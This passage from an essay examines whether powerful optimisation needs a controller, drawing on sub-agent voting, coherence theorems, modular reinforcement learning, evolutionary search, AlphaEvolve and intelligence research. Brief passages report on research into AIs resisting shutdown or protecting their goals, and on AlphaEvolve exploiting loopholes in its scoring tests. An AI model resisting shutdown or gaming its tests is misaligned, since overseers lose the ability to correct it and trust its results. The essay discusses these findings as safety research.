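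Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary example of a cycle in *Optimization*, where one variant of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. He writes that we can't interpret a system as optimising while it goes through such a cycle. His measure of optimisation in bits can't be applied either, because it needs a ranking of outcomes, which a cycle doesn't provide.

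Yudkowsky makes an exception for cycles whose intermediate states are valuable in themselves. A commenter gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. A sensible prisoner cycles through the three, choosing each time according to hunger, thirst or boredom. This is better for the prisoner than taking food every time, whereas the three voters gain nothing from their cycle.

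If each sub-agent's ranking is random, the chance of a cycle with three voters and three options is only about 6%. When there is a cycle, a fixed order of votes stops the circling. Voting on A against B, and then on the winner against C, gives C. Starting with B against C gives A, and starting with C against A gives B. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, so a part of a mind that only set this order could be a powerful run-time controller.

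### Adding up preferences

Majority voting ignores how much each sub-agent cares. Suppose the same three sub-agents score the options from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Sub-agent 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 |

A group that chooses by the totals ranks B first, then A, then C, so its preferences can't form a cycle. It chooses B over A even though most of the sub-agents prefer A, because sub-agent 2 cares more about this choice than the other two sub-agents combined.

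In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group must choose in this way:

group utility = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ

Each u is one member's utility, and each w is the weight the group gives that member. A utility is a score that also applies to gambles, so a coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth the same as a certain 5. Expected-utility theory requires choosing the option with the highest average score. Harsanyi assumed that the members and the group all obey this theory and use the same probabilities. He also assumed that whenever all the members are indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. If the group also sides with any member whose preference nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

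These conditions exclude other rules. For example, a group of two might try to make its worse-off member's score as high as possible. It can give each member 5, or toss a coin to decide which member gets 10 and which gets 0. Both members are indifferent, because each expects 5 either way. But the coin toss scores 0 under the group's rule, since one member always ends up with nothing. The group therefore prefers the certain 5 even though its members are indifferent, which violates Harsanyi's condition.

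Sub-agents with conflicting preferences can therefore form a single optimiser whose ordering none of them shares. But Harsanyi assumed that the group chooses consistently, so his theorem doesn't explain how a group could come to do so. It also doesn't determine the weights. If sub-agent 3's scores count double, C wins with 25. Doubling all of a sub-agent's scores doesn't change any choice it would make alone, so its behaviour can't reveal the right weight. The design process has to set the weights, or the sub-agents have to bargain over them.

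The sub-agents may also have a reason to lie. If sub-agent 1 reports a score of 0 for B, B's total falls to 10 and A wins.

### A committee with vetoes

A group can also avoid circles by giving every member a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth imagines a committee of two that owns a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. Neither objects to replacing a plain cheese pizza with one that has either topping. But once the committee has a pepperoni or mushroom pizza, one member will veto swapping it for the other kind.

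Nobody can exploit this committee, because it never accepts a swap that leaves a member worse off, but it still has no single utility function. Suppose it could also get a pizza with extra mushrooms. The committee would swap mushroom for extra mushroom, but it wouldn't swap pepperoni for either. If refusing a swap meant that it valued the two pizzas equally, it would value both mushroom and extra mushroom the same as pepperoni, and it would have no reason to prefer the extra mushrooms.

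Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, match those of some committee like this. We can draw each option as a point, with one axis for each member's utility. The committee accepts a move only if nobody's utility falls. The smallest number of axes that can represent the preferences this way is their "order dimension", which is two for the original pizzas.

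His real-world example is a financial market. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on earlier trades, so a market can be efficient without maximising any one utility function. He suspects that a human mind is also closer to a set of negotiating optimisers than to a single optimiser. This is only a guess, since a system can behave like a set of negotiating optimisers without having separate optimisers inside it.

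Giving each of our three voters a veto would stop them from cycling among A, B and C, but it would also leave them with whichever option they started with. Every swap makes at least one voter worse off, and that voter would block it.

### Agreements between members

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with the argument that members of such a committee have a reason to make agreements that turn it into a single maximiser.

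Their example is another shared pizza, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

From time to time, someone offers them a different pizza, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a result, they sometimes stay with mushroom when they could have reached pepperoni, which both prefer.

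Suppose that over 100 evenings John and David could swap mushroom for anchovy ten times and anchovy for pepperoni thirty times. John promises to drop his veto on the first swap. David promises to make a random draw that gives a one-in-three chance of dropping his veto on the second. On average, they gain ten anchovy pizzas and give up ten, so the net effect is that ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Each expects to be ten points better off.

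Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agreement like this is available whenever a group prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. Members will keep making agreements until no such gaps remain, and the group then acts as if it had one utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in the argument. David and John must expect the same offers, and they must think ahead when making the agreement even though they don't when accepting pizzas. They might also fail to agree on how to share the gains. The argument is harder to apply to minds because modules can't sign contracts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training might adjust the modules' preferences in advance, but then the design process would replace the agreement.

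### Whether any theorem forces a single goal

This exchange concerns the common claim that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk losing something it values. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

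The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences might swap a pizza with extra mushroom for a pepperoni one, and then the pepperoni for plain mushroom, because it can't rank either pair. It would then have a worse pizza than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the plain mushroom pizza, and it would never have to act against its own preferences. Critics replied that an agent that remembers its refusals might come to behave as if it could compare every pair of options.

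Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, but his policy protects an agent only from losses. Wentworth and Lorell's later argument is about missed gains, and their committee misses some of these gains even though it never accepts a bad swap.

The committee could try to collect these gains without settling every comparison, by planning a series of evenings in advance. But if plans can include random draws, any plan that can't be changed to benefit every member maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The committee therefore follows Harsanyi's formula for as long as that plan lasts. It could choose different weights for its next plan, which a single maximiser wouldn't do, so the argument for one goal, though strong within a plan, is weaker over a lifetime.

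The question matters for AI safety. Thornley hoped to use gaps in an AI's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown, and Wentworth and Lorell were partly responding to that proposal. If the AI has a reason to fill those gaps, the protection may not last.

### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wants a theory that treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. In his post *Coalitional agency*, he starts from the worry that AIs will simplify their goals as they become more intelligent, until they pursue only one, and considers how they might resist this to protect their existing goals. In 2025 he proposed looking for a theory that would apply equally to an agent, its parts and the groups it belongs to. He thought neither expected-utility theory nor its main rival was fully satisfactory, and he presented his own ideas as half-formed.

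Lack of trust is one reason to think that a coalition of sub-agents differs from a weighted sum of their goals. A married couple might make the most consistent decisions if one partner made them all and gave the other's wishes full weight. Few people would agree to that, because nothing would stop the partner in charge from ignoring the other's wishes. Each partner would rather keep some power, even if their decisions sometimes clash.

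Another reason is that sub-agents may understand the world in different terms. One might propose a clever plan that another can't follow but still recognises as the kind that usually fails. They disagree about probabilities as well as goals, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply. A coalition could still take the second sub-agent's warning into account.

But a unified agent could also consult advisers and do what a coalition of them would endorse, so these advantages don't require a mind made of sub-agents. The idea also has no good mathematics yet, according to *Hierarchical Agency*, which requires a theory to treat the parts and the whole as the same kind of thing. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent.

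### Four needs in one simulated animal

A series of experiments published in 2022 and 2023 assigned a separate sub-agent to each of an animal's needs. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the work is still a useful direct comparison with a unified learner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version.

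Their simulated animal lives on a grid with a different resource in each corner, and it sees only the three-by-three patch of squares around it. It has four internal levels, such as water and blood sugar. Each level falls slowly and rises when the animal stands near the matching resource. All four start at 0.5, and the animal has to raise them to 5 and keep them there during a single life of 30,000 steps.

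The unified learner was one network with one reward, based on all four levels. The modular learner had four smaller networks, which all received the same information but were each rewarded only for their own level. At every step, each network scored the four possible moves. The scores for each move were added with equal weight, and the animal made the move with the highest total. If the food network scores north at 5 and east at 4, and the water network scores north at 0 and east at 3, the animal goes east. Both learners had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers.

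Programs like these usually need to make random moves at first to discover what works. The unified learner did better when this period was longer, but the modular learner matched or beat the best unified one with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the sub-agents explore for each other. When the thirst sub-agent determines where the learner goes, the hunger sub-agent may learn where the food is.

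Halfway through the animal's life, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far outside its normal range. The modular learner kept the other three levels steady, while the unified learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain much of this second result. The unified learner's reward was the fall in the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. If the other levels are on target, reducing one deviation from 2 to 1 earns 3 points. If another level is stuck 15 away from its target, the same improvement earns about 0.03. The module responsible for the improved level would still earn 3, as would a unified learner rewarded for reducing the sum of the squared deviations. The test therefore shows that a badly chosen single reward can fail, but not that every single reward would.

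The team's fuller paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular learners had advantages in various simulated environments. They were robust when the environment changed and kept working well as the number of needs increased.

The designers contributed a lot to this success by creating one sub-agent for each need and making the needs independent. Each sub-agent's own level therefore showed how well it was doing. This solves much of the credit-assignment problem in advance, as separate lamps do for the lock.

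Modules can also help without having separate goals. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular networks were better than unified ones at learning whether to rely on what they observed or on their own predictions. The unified networks did worse on unfamiliar tasks even after ten times as much training.

*An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) starts from the idea that a set of different policies can adapt to new tasks without losing what it has learned, and adds a mechanism for arbitrating among them. Dulberg and colleagues had earlier suggested adding another learner to adjust how much each need counts. Either addition would bring back some run-time control.

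### When disagreement helps

The simulated animal can tolerate disagreement among its sub-agents because it can satisfy its needs in turn and a detour adds only a few steps. It also starts out knowing nothing about the grid, so it often learns something from a detour. Like the prisoner who alternates between food, water and a book, it may seem to change its mind constantly while doing better in every respect.

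Disagreement does more harm when progress towards one goal undoes progress towards another. For example, an animal might be in a long corridor with food at one end and water at the other. If it walks towards the food, turns round as it gets thirstier, and turns round again as it gets hungrier, it could die without reaching either. It would survive if it satisfied one need before pursuing the other. A veto over changes of direction would make it do this, but would be dangerous if a predator appeared.

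Demski distinguishes selection, where an optimiser can test many options, from control, where it gets only one attempt. In selection, sub-agents with different preferences will test a wider range. In control, they need a way to settle their differences before they act, and they have to keep to the result long enough to finish. Adding up their scores can settle the differences without a controller, but it doesn't make them keep to the result, so an animal could still abandon a journey partway.

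## How good a designer trial and error is

Natural selection produced the human brain without a controller to settle conflicts or keep it to a plan. It is therefore the favourite example of people who think powerful optimisation doesn't need a controller. It was certainly powerful, though slow and wasteful. But before we draw lessons about minds from it, we need to know what made its search feasible and whether our ancestors were just lucky.

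### Two watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora makes small units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

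If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus will finish a watch in only about 43 of a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten units without an interruption. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

Simon's arithmetic was slightly wrong. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives the correct averages as 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon compared the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished unit. He told readers not to take his number seriously, and thought his assumptions probably understated Hora's advantage.

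Ashby made a similar calculation in a 1956 paper, which appears in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possible values each. Testing every combination at one per second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. At a trillion per second, it would still take more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years, so a faster machine hardly helps. If you can test each component separately, there are only 100,000 values to try, which takes a little over a day at one per second.

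Both calculations depend on partial successes lasting. Evolution can't choose to build in units, as Hora did, so a complex organ can evolve in stages only if the partial versions happen to help their owners, or at least do them little harm. Simon concluded that complex things in nature tend to consist of parts within parts because other complex forms haven't had time to evolve.

Ashby thought this sort of search suits the world fairly well. In nature, small changes usually have small effects, so the result of one trial is evidence about similar ones. The search suits chess less well, since moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. Ashby thought evolution would have been far slower if nature were more like chess.

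### Bits per generation

Even when partial success counts, each generation provides limited information about what works. If half of the organisms survive to reproduce, selection has picked one of two halves, which is one bit of information. In the simplest model, where organisms just copy themselves, a population can't gain more than this per generation.

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or about 300,000 generations at 20 years each. By this reasoning, selection has supplied at most 300,000 bits since then, which is about 37 kilobytes, or a few thousand words of plain text. In a population of 16,384, a new mutation needs 14 halvings, or 14 bits, to spread from one member to all, so 300,000 bits would be enough for about 21,000 such changes in a row.

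Yudkowsky once argued, in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that the one-bit limit applies to the whole gene pool of a mammal species, even with sexual reproduction. He added that selection mostly maintains existing genetic information. Copying errors affect about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and selection has to remove the harmful ones. If each removal requires a death, a species can't maintain much more than 100 million useful bases.

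*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) defends an even lower limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of the organism. Worden first published this limit in 1995, and he says that his derivation allows for sexual reproduction. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a web page, objects that he neglects how sex recombines genes and how competition among sperm can change a species' genes without any organism dying. It also rejects his conclusion that humans can't have an inborn device for learning language because there was no time for one to evolve.

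In the textbook chapter "Why have sex?", MacKay (2002) analysed a model in which each site in the genome has a good version and a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. If all the variation comes from mutation, a population gains at most about one good version per generation. If parents also mix their genes through sex, the gain per generation can be proportional to the square root of the number of sites.

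Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a good and a bad version that are equally common. The average organism has 5,000 good versions, and nearly all have between 4,900 and 5,100. Suppose also that only the better half breeds in each of ten generations, with no new mutations. If the organisms only copy themselves, the best one in 1,024 of the original types will take over, with about 5,170 good versions. If they mix their genes at random, the average rises to about 5,320. Fewer than one in ten billion of the original organisms would have had that many.

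Selection still removes half the population each generation, which is one bit. But mixing combines good versions of genes from different survivors, so the next round of selection starts with better organisms. Ten bits of selection therefore produce organisms that count as more than 30 bits of optimisation compared with the original population. The low and high limits may partly measure different things, since one counts the information in the choice of survivors and the other counts the good versions of genes in the result.

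MacKay's result depends on the benefits of good gene versions adding up. If the versions help only in particular combinations, mixing can break up a good set as easily as it creates one. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, also finds that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity, but only if the genetic code is "distributed", meaning that the information about a trait is spread over many genes. Human height, for example, depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects.

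When readers told Yudkowsky about MacKay's work, he found the logic persuasive and wrote a simulation to test it. Larger genomes didn't support as much extra information in the simulation as the square-root rule predicts, but he said he didn't fully understand the program's behaviour. Comparisons between mammals suggest that his limit on maintenance was too strict, because selection seems to preserve about 8% of the human genome, or 250 million bases. Sex may explain part of the difference, because when an organism with several harmful mutations doesn't reproduce, all of them are removed from the gene pool together.

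A process that selects with only a few bits could still produce something powerful. In an example of Ashby's, a man hesitates between two plumbers, Brown and Green, then makes a one-bit choice by telling his secretary to phone Green. The secretary has to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit choice. Natural selection could likewise use relatively few bits to produce a brain that then makes far larger selections.

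### How sex assigns credit

Recombination also helps with credit assignment. The lock with a shared dial shows how many of its 20 switches are right, but not which ones. Suppose we try 1,000 random settings and record the reading for each. The settings with switch 7 in the right position will average about 10.5, and the others about 9.5. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large between two groups of 500, so we can tell which position is right. We can use the same 1,000 readings to find the right positions of the other 19 switches.

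A sexual population does something similar. Sex puts each gene into many different combinations with other genes, so a gene's average success reflects its own contribution. In an asexual population, a good gene succeeds or fails with whatever other genes are in its lineage.

In 2014 Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani proved that selection in a sexual population resembles a well-known learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. The algorithm divides its reliance among several options and updates the shares after every round:

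new share = old share × (payoff of this option ÷ average payoff of all options)

In the population, the options are the versions of a gene, a version's share is how common it is, and its payoff is the average fitness of its carriers. If half the population carries a version that gives its carriers 2% more offspring, its share rises from 50% to about 50.5% in one generation. If the advantage stays the same, the share reaches about 88% after a hundred generations. Boosting multiplies the weights of its training examples in much the same way.

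In the proof, the genes are like players in a game who all receive the same payoff, the fitness of the whole organism. Each gene's versions become more or less common according to their own average results, without any information about the other genes. Credit is therefore assigned across thousands of genes without a central process that tracks what each one contributes.

The proof assumes weak selection and a population in which versions of different genes combine almost at random. Reshef Meir and David Parkes later showed that the match holds without these assumptions, but concluded that it guarantees less about the population's fitness than Chastain and colleagues had claimed. The reason for caution is that if new versions of two genes help when they occur together but either one does harm alone, both will tend to disappear while they are rare.

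### What selection can't reach

Leslie Valiant, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning, asked in 2009 which kinds of behaviour can evolve in a realistic amount of time. In his model, an organism has a rule that gives a response to every situation, and an ideal rule always gives the best response. Each generation produces a limited number of mutated rules. Each rule's score is how often it matches the ideal rule over a limited number of experiences. Selection keeps a rule with a clearly better score if there is one, and otherwise a rule that does about as well as the old one.

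Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal rule, whichever rule in the class that is. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences must grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This limit excludes processes that would eventually succeed but take longer than the age of the universe.

Suppose an animal should act only when three conditions all hold, and each holds half the time, independently of the others. An animal that checks only one condition makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. Checking two raises this to 87.5%, and checking all three raises it to 100%. Each added check brings a visible improvement, and Valiant proved that rules of this type are evolvable under these assumptions.

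Now suppose there are twenty switches, and the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of those in a secret subset are up. A rule based on any other subset, even one that is almost right, matches the ideal rule in exactly half of all situations. There are more than a million of these wrong rules, and because they all score the same, the scores don't show which is nearest, as with the single-lamp lock. Valiant showed that odd-or-even rules like this aren't evolvable.

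But the problem is easy for a learner who can examine the experiences one at a time. Each one gives an equation about which switches are in the subset, and about 22 random experiences are usually enough to identify the subset. Selection loses this information because it compares only total scores.

Vitaly Feldman later showed that the evolvable classes are essentially those that any algorithm could learn from such scores alone. An intelligent controller that received only the scores would therefore face the same limit. To get past it, the controller would need better access to the evidence, which is one advantage a brain has over the evolutionary process that produced it.

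### Whether evolution improves its own search

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes natural selection as an accidental and extremely inefficient optimiser that "basically just started happening one day". He finds it remarkable that it works at all, since nothing had optimised it. Its products have become enormously complex, but the search process is still little more than mutation, recombination and selection. He thinks genes have very rarely improved the search itself, and counts sex, cells and DNA among the exceptions. He writes that any good programmer would think of these ideas within ten minutes, yet they were so important that biologists organise the history of life around them.

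In 2016 the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution can learn to evolve better. Mutations may be random, but their effects on the body depend on how genes affect one another's activity, and those connections between genes evolve too. For example, legs of unequal length are a handicap, so selection favours connections that make both legs grow together. A later mutation can then lengthen both at once. Watson and Szathmáry point out that repeated selection strengthens these connections much as some learning rules strengthen those in a neural network.

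The *Facilitated Variation* simulations support this to some extent. Their logic circuits were non-modular when the goal stayed fixed. When the goals kept changing but shared the same smaller operations, the circuits evolved a structure that let them adapt faster, including to new goals of the same kind.

In reply to the objection that selection can't prepare for the future, Watson and Szathmáry argue that no learner can see the future, and that learning works when new problems share some structure with old ones. I think they are right that Yudkowsky draws too sharp a line between the search and its products. But the improvements they describe take many generations and help only with familiar kinds of change, so evolution could learn in this way and still be very inefficient.

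### A success we were bound to observe

Unguided evolution produced human intelligence, but this may be very weak evidence about how hard that is to do. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warned that inferring it can't be very hard ignores who is making the observation. Human-level intelligence might evolve on one in ten planets with life, or on one in 10²⁰. In either case, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it did evolve.

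Other species can be better evidence, because we could be here to ask the question even if they were stupid. Octopuses and crows both solve problems well, and our last common ancestor with the octopus was probably something like a worm. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal isn't extremely unlikely once animals with simple nervous systems exist. It isn't evidence about the steps that only our ancestors took, or about those that came before nervous systems.

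Shulman and Bostrom also consider the view that we should give more credit to theories that imply more observers exist. On this view, our existence does suggest that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

The warning also applies to estimates of the computation required. Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputers manage around 10¹⁸. His range assumes that one run would succeed. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, we should expect to need a million runs.

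### Evolving computer programs

Computer scientists have run small versions of evolution since the 1960s. In *Understanding non-modular functionality*, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated an experiment by Melanie Mitchell in which a simulated robot collects cans on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot has no memory and can see only its own square and the four next to it. Its program is a list of 243 numbers, one for each situation it can meet, and each number stands for one of seven actions. There are about 10²⁰⁵ possible programs.

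The first programs were random. The simulation chose the best ones as parents, combined halves of two parents to make each new program, and occasionally added mutations. After 800 generations, the best programs began to outscore a simple one written by a human, and they eventually reached 480 points to its 420. They used a trick that people wouldn't usually think of. When the robot is standing on a can with other cans beside it, it sometimes leaves that can in place as a marker and explores first.

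Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found that the trick consists of many separately evolved responses spread across the program, and whether one helps depends on the others. Trial and error can therefore beat a human designer at a small task, but it doesn't necessarily produce the tidy specialised modules a designer would use.

This kind of search rarely scales to ordinary software, because nearly every random change to a long program breaks it. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which gets its changes from language models instead. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve stores the good versions, shows some of them to a language model, and asks for an improvement. It then tests the new program and may store it too.

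AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. The researchers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Google says that AlphaEvolve's improved scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that a faster piece of code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

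AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals from a language model, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions. Testing the proposals can still take a lot of computing, and the researchers consider around 100 hours reasonable for a single candidate. ShinkaEvolve, released by Sakana AI later in 2025, set a new record for packing 26 circles into a square after only about 150 proposals.

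### Why the proposals aren't blind

Random mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics, so its suggestions are much more likely to work than random edits, even when it can't predict which one will succeed. The model therefore does part of the optimisation, as good modules do in Hanson's toolbox, and testing only has to do the rest.

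Writing about AI development in general, Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Engineers can make large leaps because they partly understand what a change will do, while natural selection mostly has to move in small steps.

AlphaEvolve's success is therefore weak evidence that blind trial and error is powerful, but selection still contributes to its results. The results were clearly worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary part and kept asking the model to improve the original program. They were also worse when the researchers used only a smaller, weaker language model.

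The test matters just as much. It has to recognise partial success, and a person has to write it. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it sometimes found loopholes in their tests instead of better mathematics. Natural selection can't be exploited in the same way, because the test is whether an organism survives and reproduces.

### Following a slope

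Language models get most of their knowledge from gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It also differs from trial and error, which changes something, checks the overall score and keeps the change if the score improves. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections at once to reduce it.

The difference is large because networks have so many connections. In a network with a million connections, a small random change typically moves the score about a thousandth as much as a change of the same size in the best direction, and half of all random changes make the score worse. Calculating the best direction takes about as much work as running the network three times. The training procedure can calculate it because it has access to every connection and to exactly how each one affects the output, whereas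 natural selection has no such access to the workings of an animal.

The differences between a population's members give a rough estimate of the slope, as the 1,000 settings of the lock did. The gap can also narrow when the only feedback is a final score, as in the Atari comparison Gwern cites, where it was at most tenfold.

Gradient descent shares some of evolution's weaknesses. It moves in small steps, so it needs small changes towards a solution to improve the score. Networks trained this way have great difficulty learning to tell whether an odd number of switches are up in a large secret subset, because the gradient gives almost no information about which switches are in the subset. Gradient descent also can't work directly on ordinary program code, where changing a character usually doesn't make the program slightly better, so AlphaEvolve selects among finished programs instead.

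TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026, combines the two methods. A language model proposes solutions to one problem and a test scores them, as in AlphaEvolve, but gradient descent then adjusts the model itself to make more proposals like the successful ones. Using an open model, the researchers slightly improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and wrote faster code for graphics chips. They report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, excluding the training of the original model.

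## What human intelligence and the brain show

Natural selection runs without a controller, but it may have produced a brain that has one. Psychologists have looked for signs of a general ability in correlations between people's test scores, and neuroscientists have looked for a controller in brain scans and in patients with brain damage.

### The positive manifold

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if one measures vocabulary and another involves finding the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, g, that contributes to performance on every test. His theory quickly became dominant, as Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) recount in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*.

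In Spearman's model, a test score is the sum of g and an ability specific to that test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with g, and two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a pattern test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on intelligence tests.

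Psychologists still disagree about what g is. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists several candidates, including mental energy (Spearman's suggestion) and mental speed. It's also possible that g only summarises performance across tests, as a decathlon score summarises performance across ten events without causing any of it.

Even if g is a real common cause, it need not be a general-purpose mechanism, because it describes differences between people. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and seats than cheap ones, but no part of a car does the work of all three. The common cause is the manufacturer's budget, which is part of the design process, not the car. Similarly, genes that slightly affect every neuron could raise or lower all of a person's abilities together, even in a brain made entirely of separate modules. And if everyone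 had an identical general-purpose mechanism, it would cause no differences between people, so g wouldn't reflect it.

### Correlations without a general ability

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the correlations between test scores didn't require a general factor. In his model, the mind has many small "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them.

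Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and the strength of each varies from person to person independently of the rest. Test A uses 400 of them and test B uses 600. On average, 240 bonds will be in both samples, and the correlation between the scores is

240 ÷ √(400 × 600) = √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49

The scores correlate because the tests share bonds, although no bond is general and the bonds are independent of one another. Test C, which uses half of the bonds, would correlate at about 0.45 with test A and 0.55 with test B. Under Spearman's method, a single general factor would perfectly explain the three correlations between the tests, with loadings of 0.63 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.71 for C. These loadings are the square roots of the shares of bonds that the tests use (0.4, 0.6 and 0.5), and a single factor would fit any number of such tests in the same way.

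Tredoux (2025) notes in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson denied that the bonds accurately described how the mind works. Tredoux argues that the model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. He has a point about the mathematics, because the total strength of a person's bonds correlates with test A at 0.63, exactly as g would. But this total is like a decathlon score, since nothing in the mind has to calculate or use it.

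A more recent explanation is that separate abilities help one another grow. For example, someone who reasons well can work out what an unfamiliar word means, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn new ways of reasoning. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), called this mutualism. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

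growth rate of xᵢ = aᵢ × xᵢ × (Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ) ÷ Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from the other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus that help.

Suppose a child has two abilities that would reach 13 and 8 without help (their K values), and each gains a quarter of the other's level (each M is 0.25). They will level off at 16 and 12, because 13 plus a quarter of 12 is 16, and 8 plus a quarter of 16 is 12. If the K values vary independently and equally widely between people, the adult levels will correlate at 0.47. That correlation is almost the same as in Thomson's example, and again there is no general ability.

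Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They think most tests rely on a shared set of executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and on processes specific to words, shapes or other material. Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a person solves a puzzle only if a visual stage and an executive stage both succeed, and these succeed 90% and 50% of the time. The person solves it 45% of the time. Perfect vision would increase this only to 50%, while an executive stage that succeeded 90% of the time would increase it to 81%. A weak executive process therefore limits performance on many tests at once, which makes their scores correlate.

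Of the alternatives to Spearman's theory, Kovacs and Conway's gives the most support to the idea of a run-time controller, because its shared processes do the sort of work people expect of an executive. But Kovacs and Conway describe several such processes, and they treat g as a summary of the test scores rather than their cause.

### Telling the explanations apart

*Measuring mental capacity* concludes that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works, so more test scores of the usual kind won't settle which is right. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of research notes, tentatively suggests a possible way to tell them apart. If g were all that the tests had in common, people's expected scores on several tests would lie along a single line, whereas many bonds would let them fall anywhere.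 Random variation would blur the line, though.

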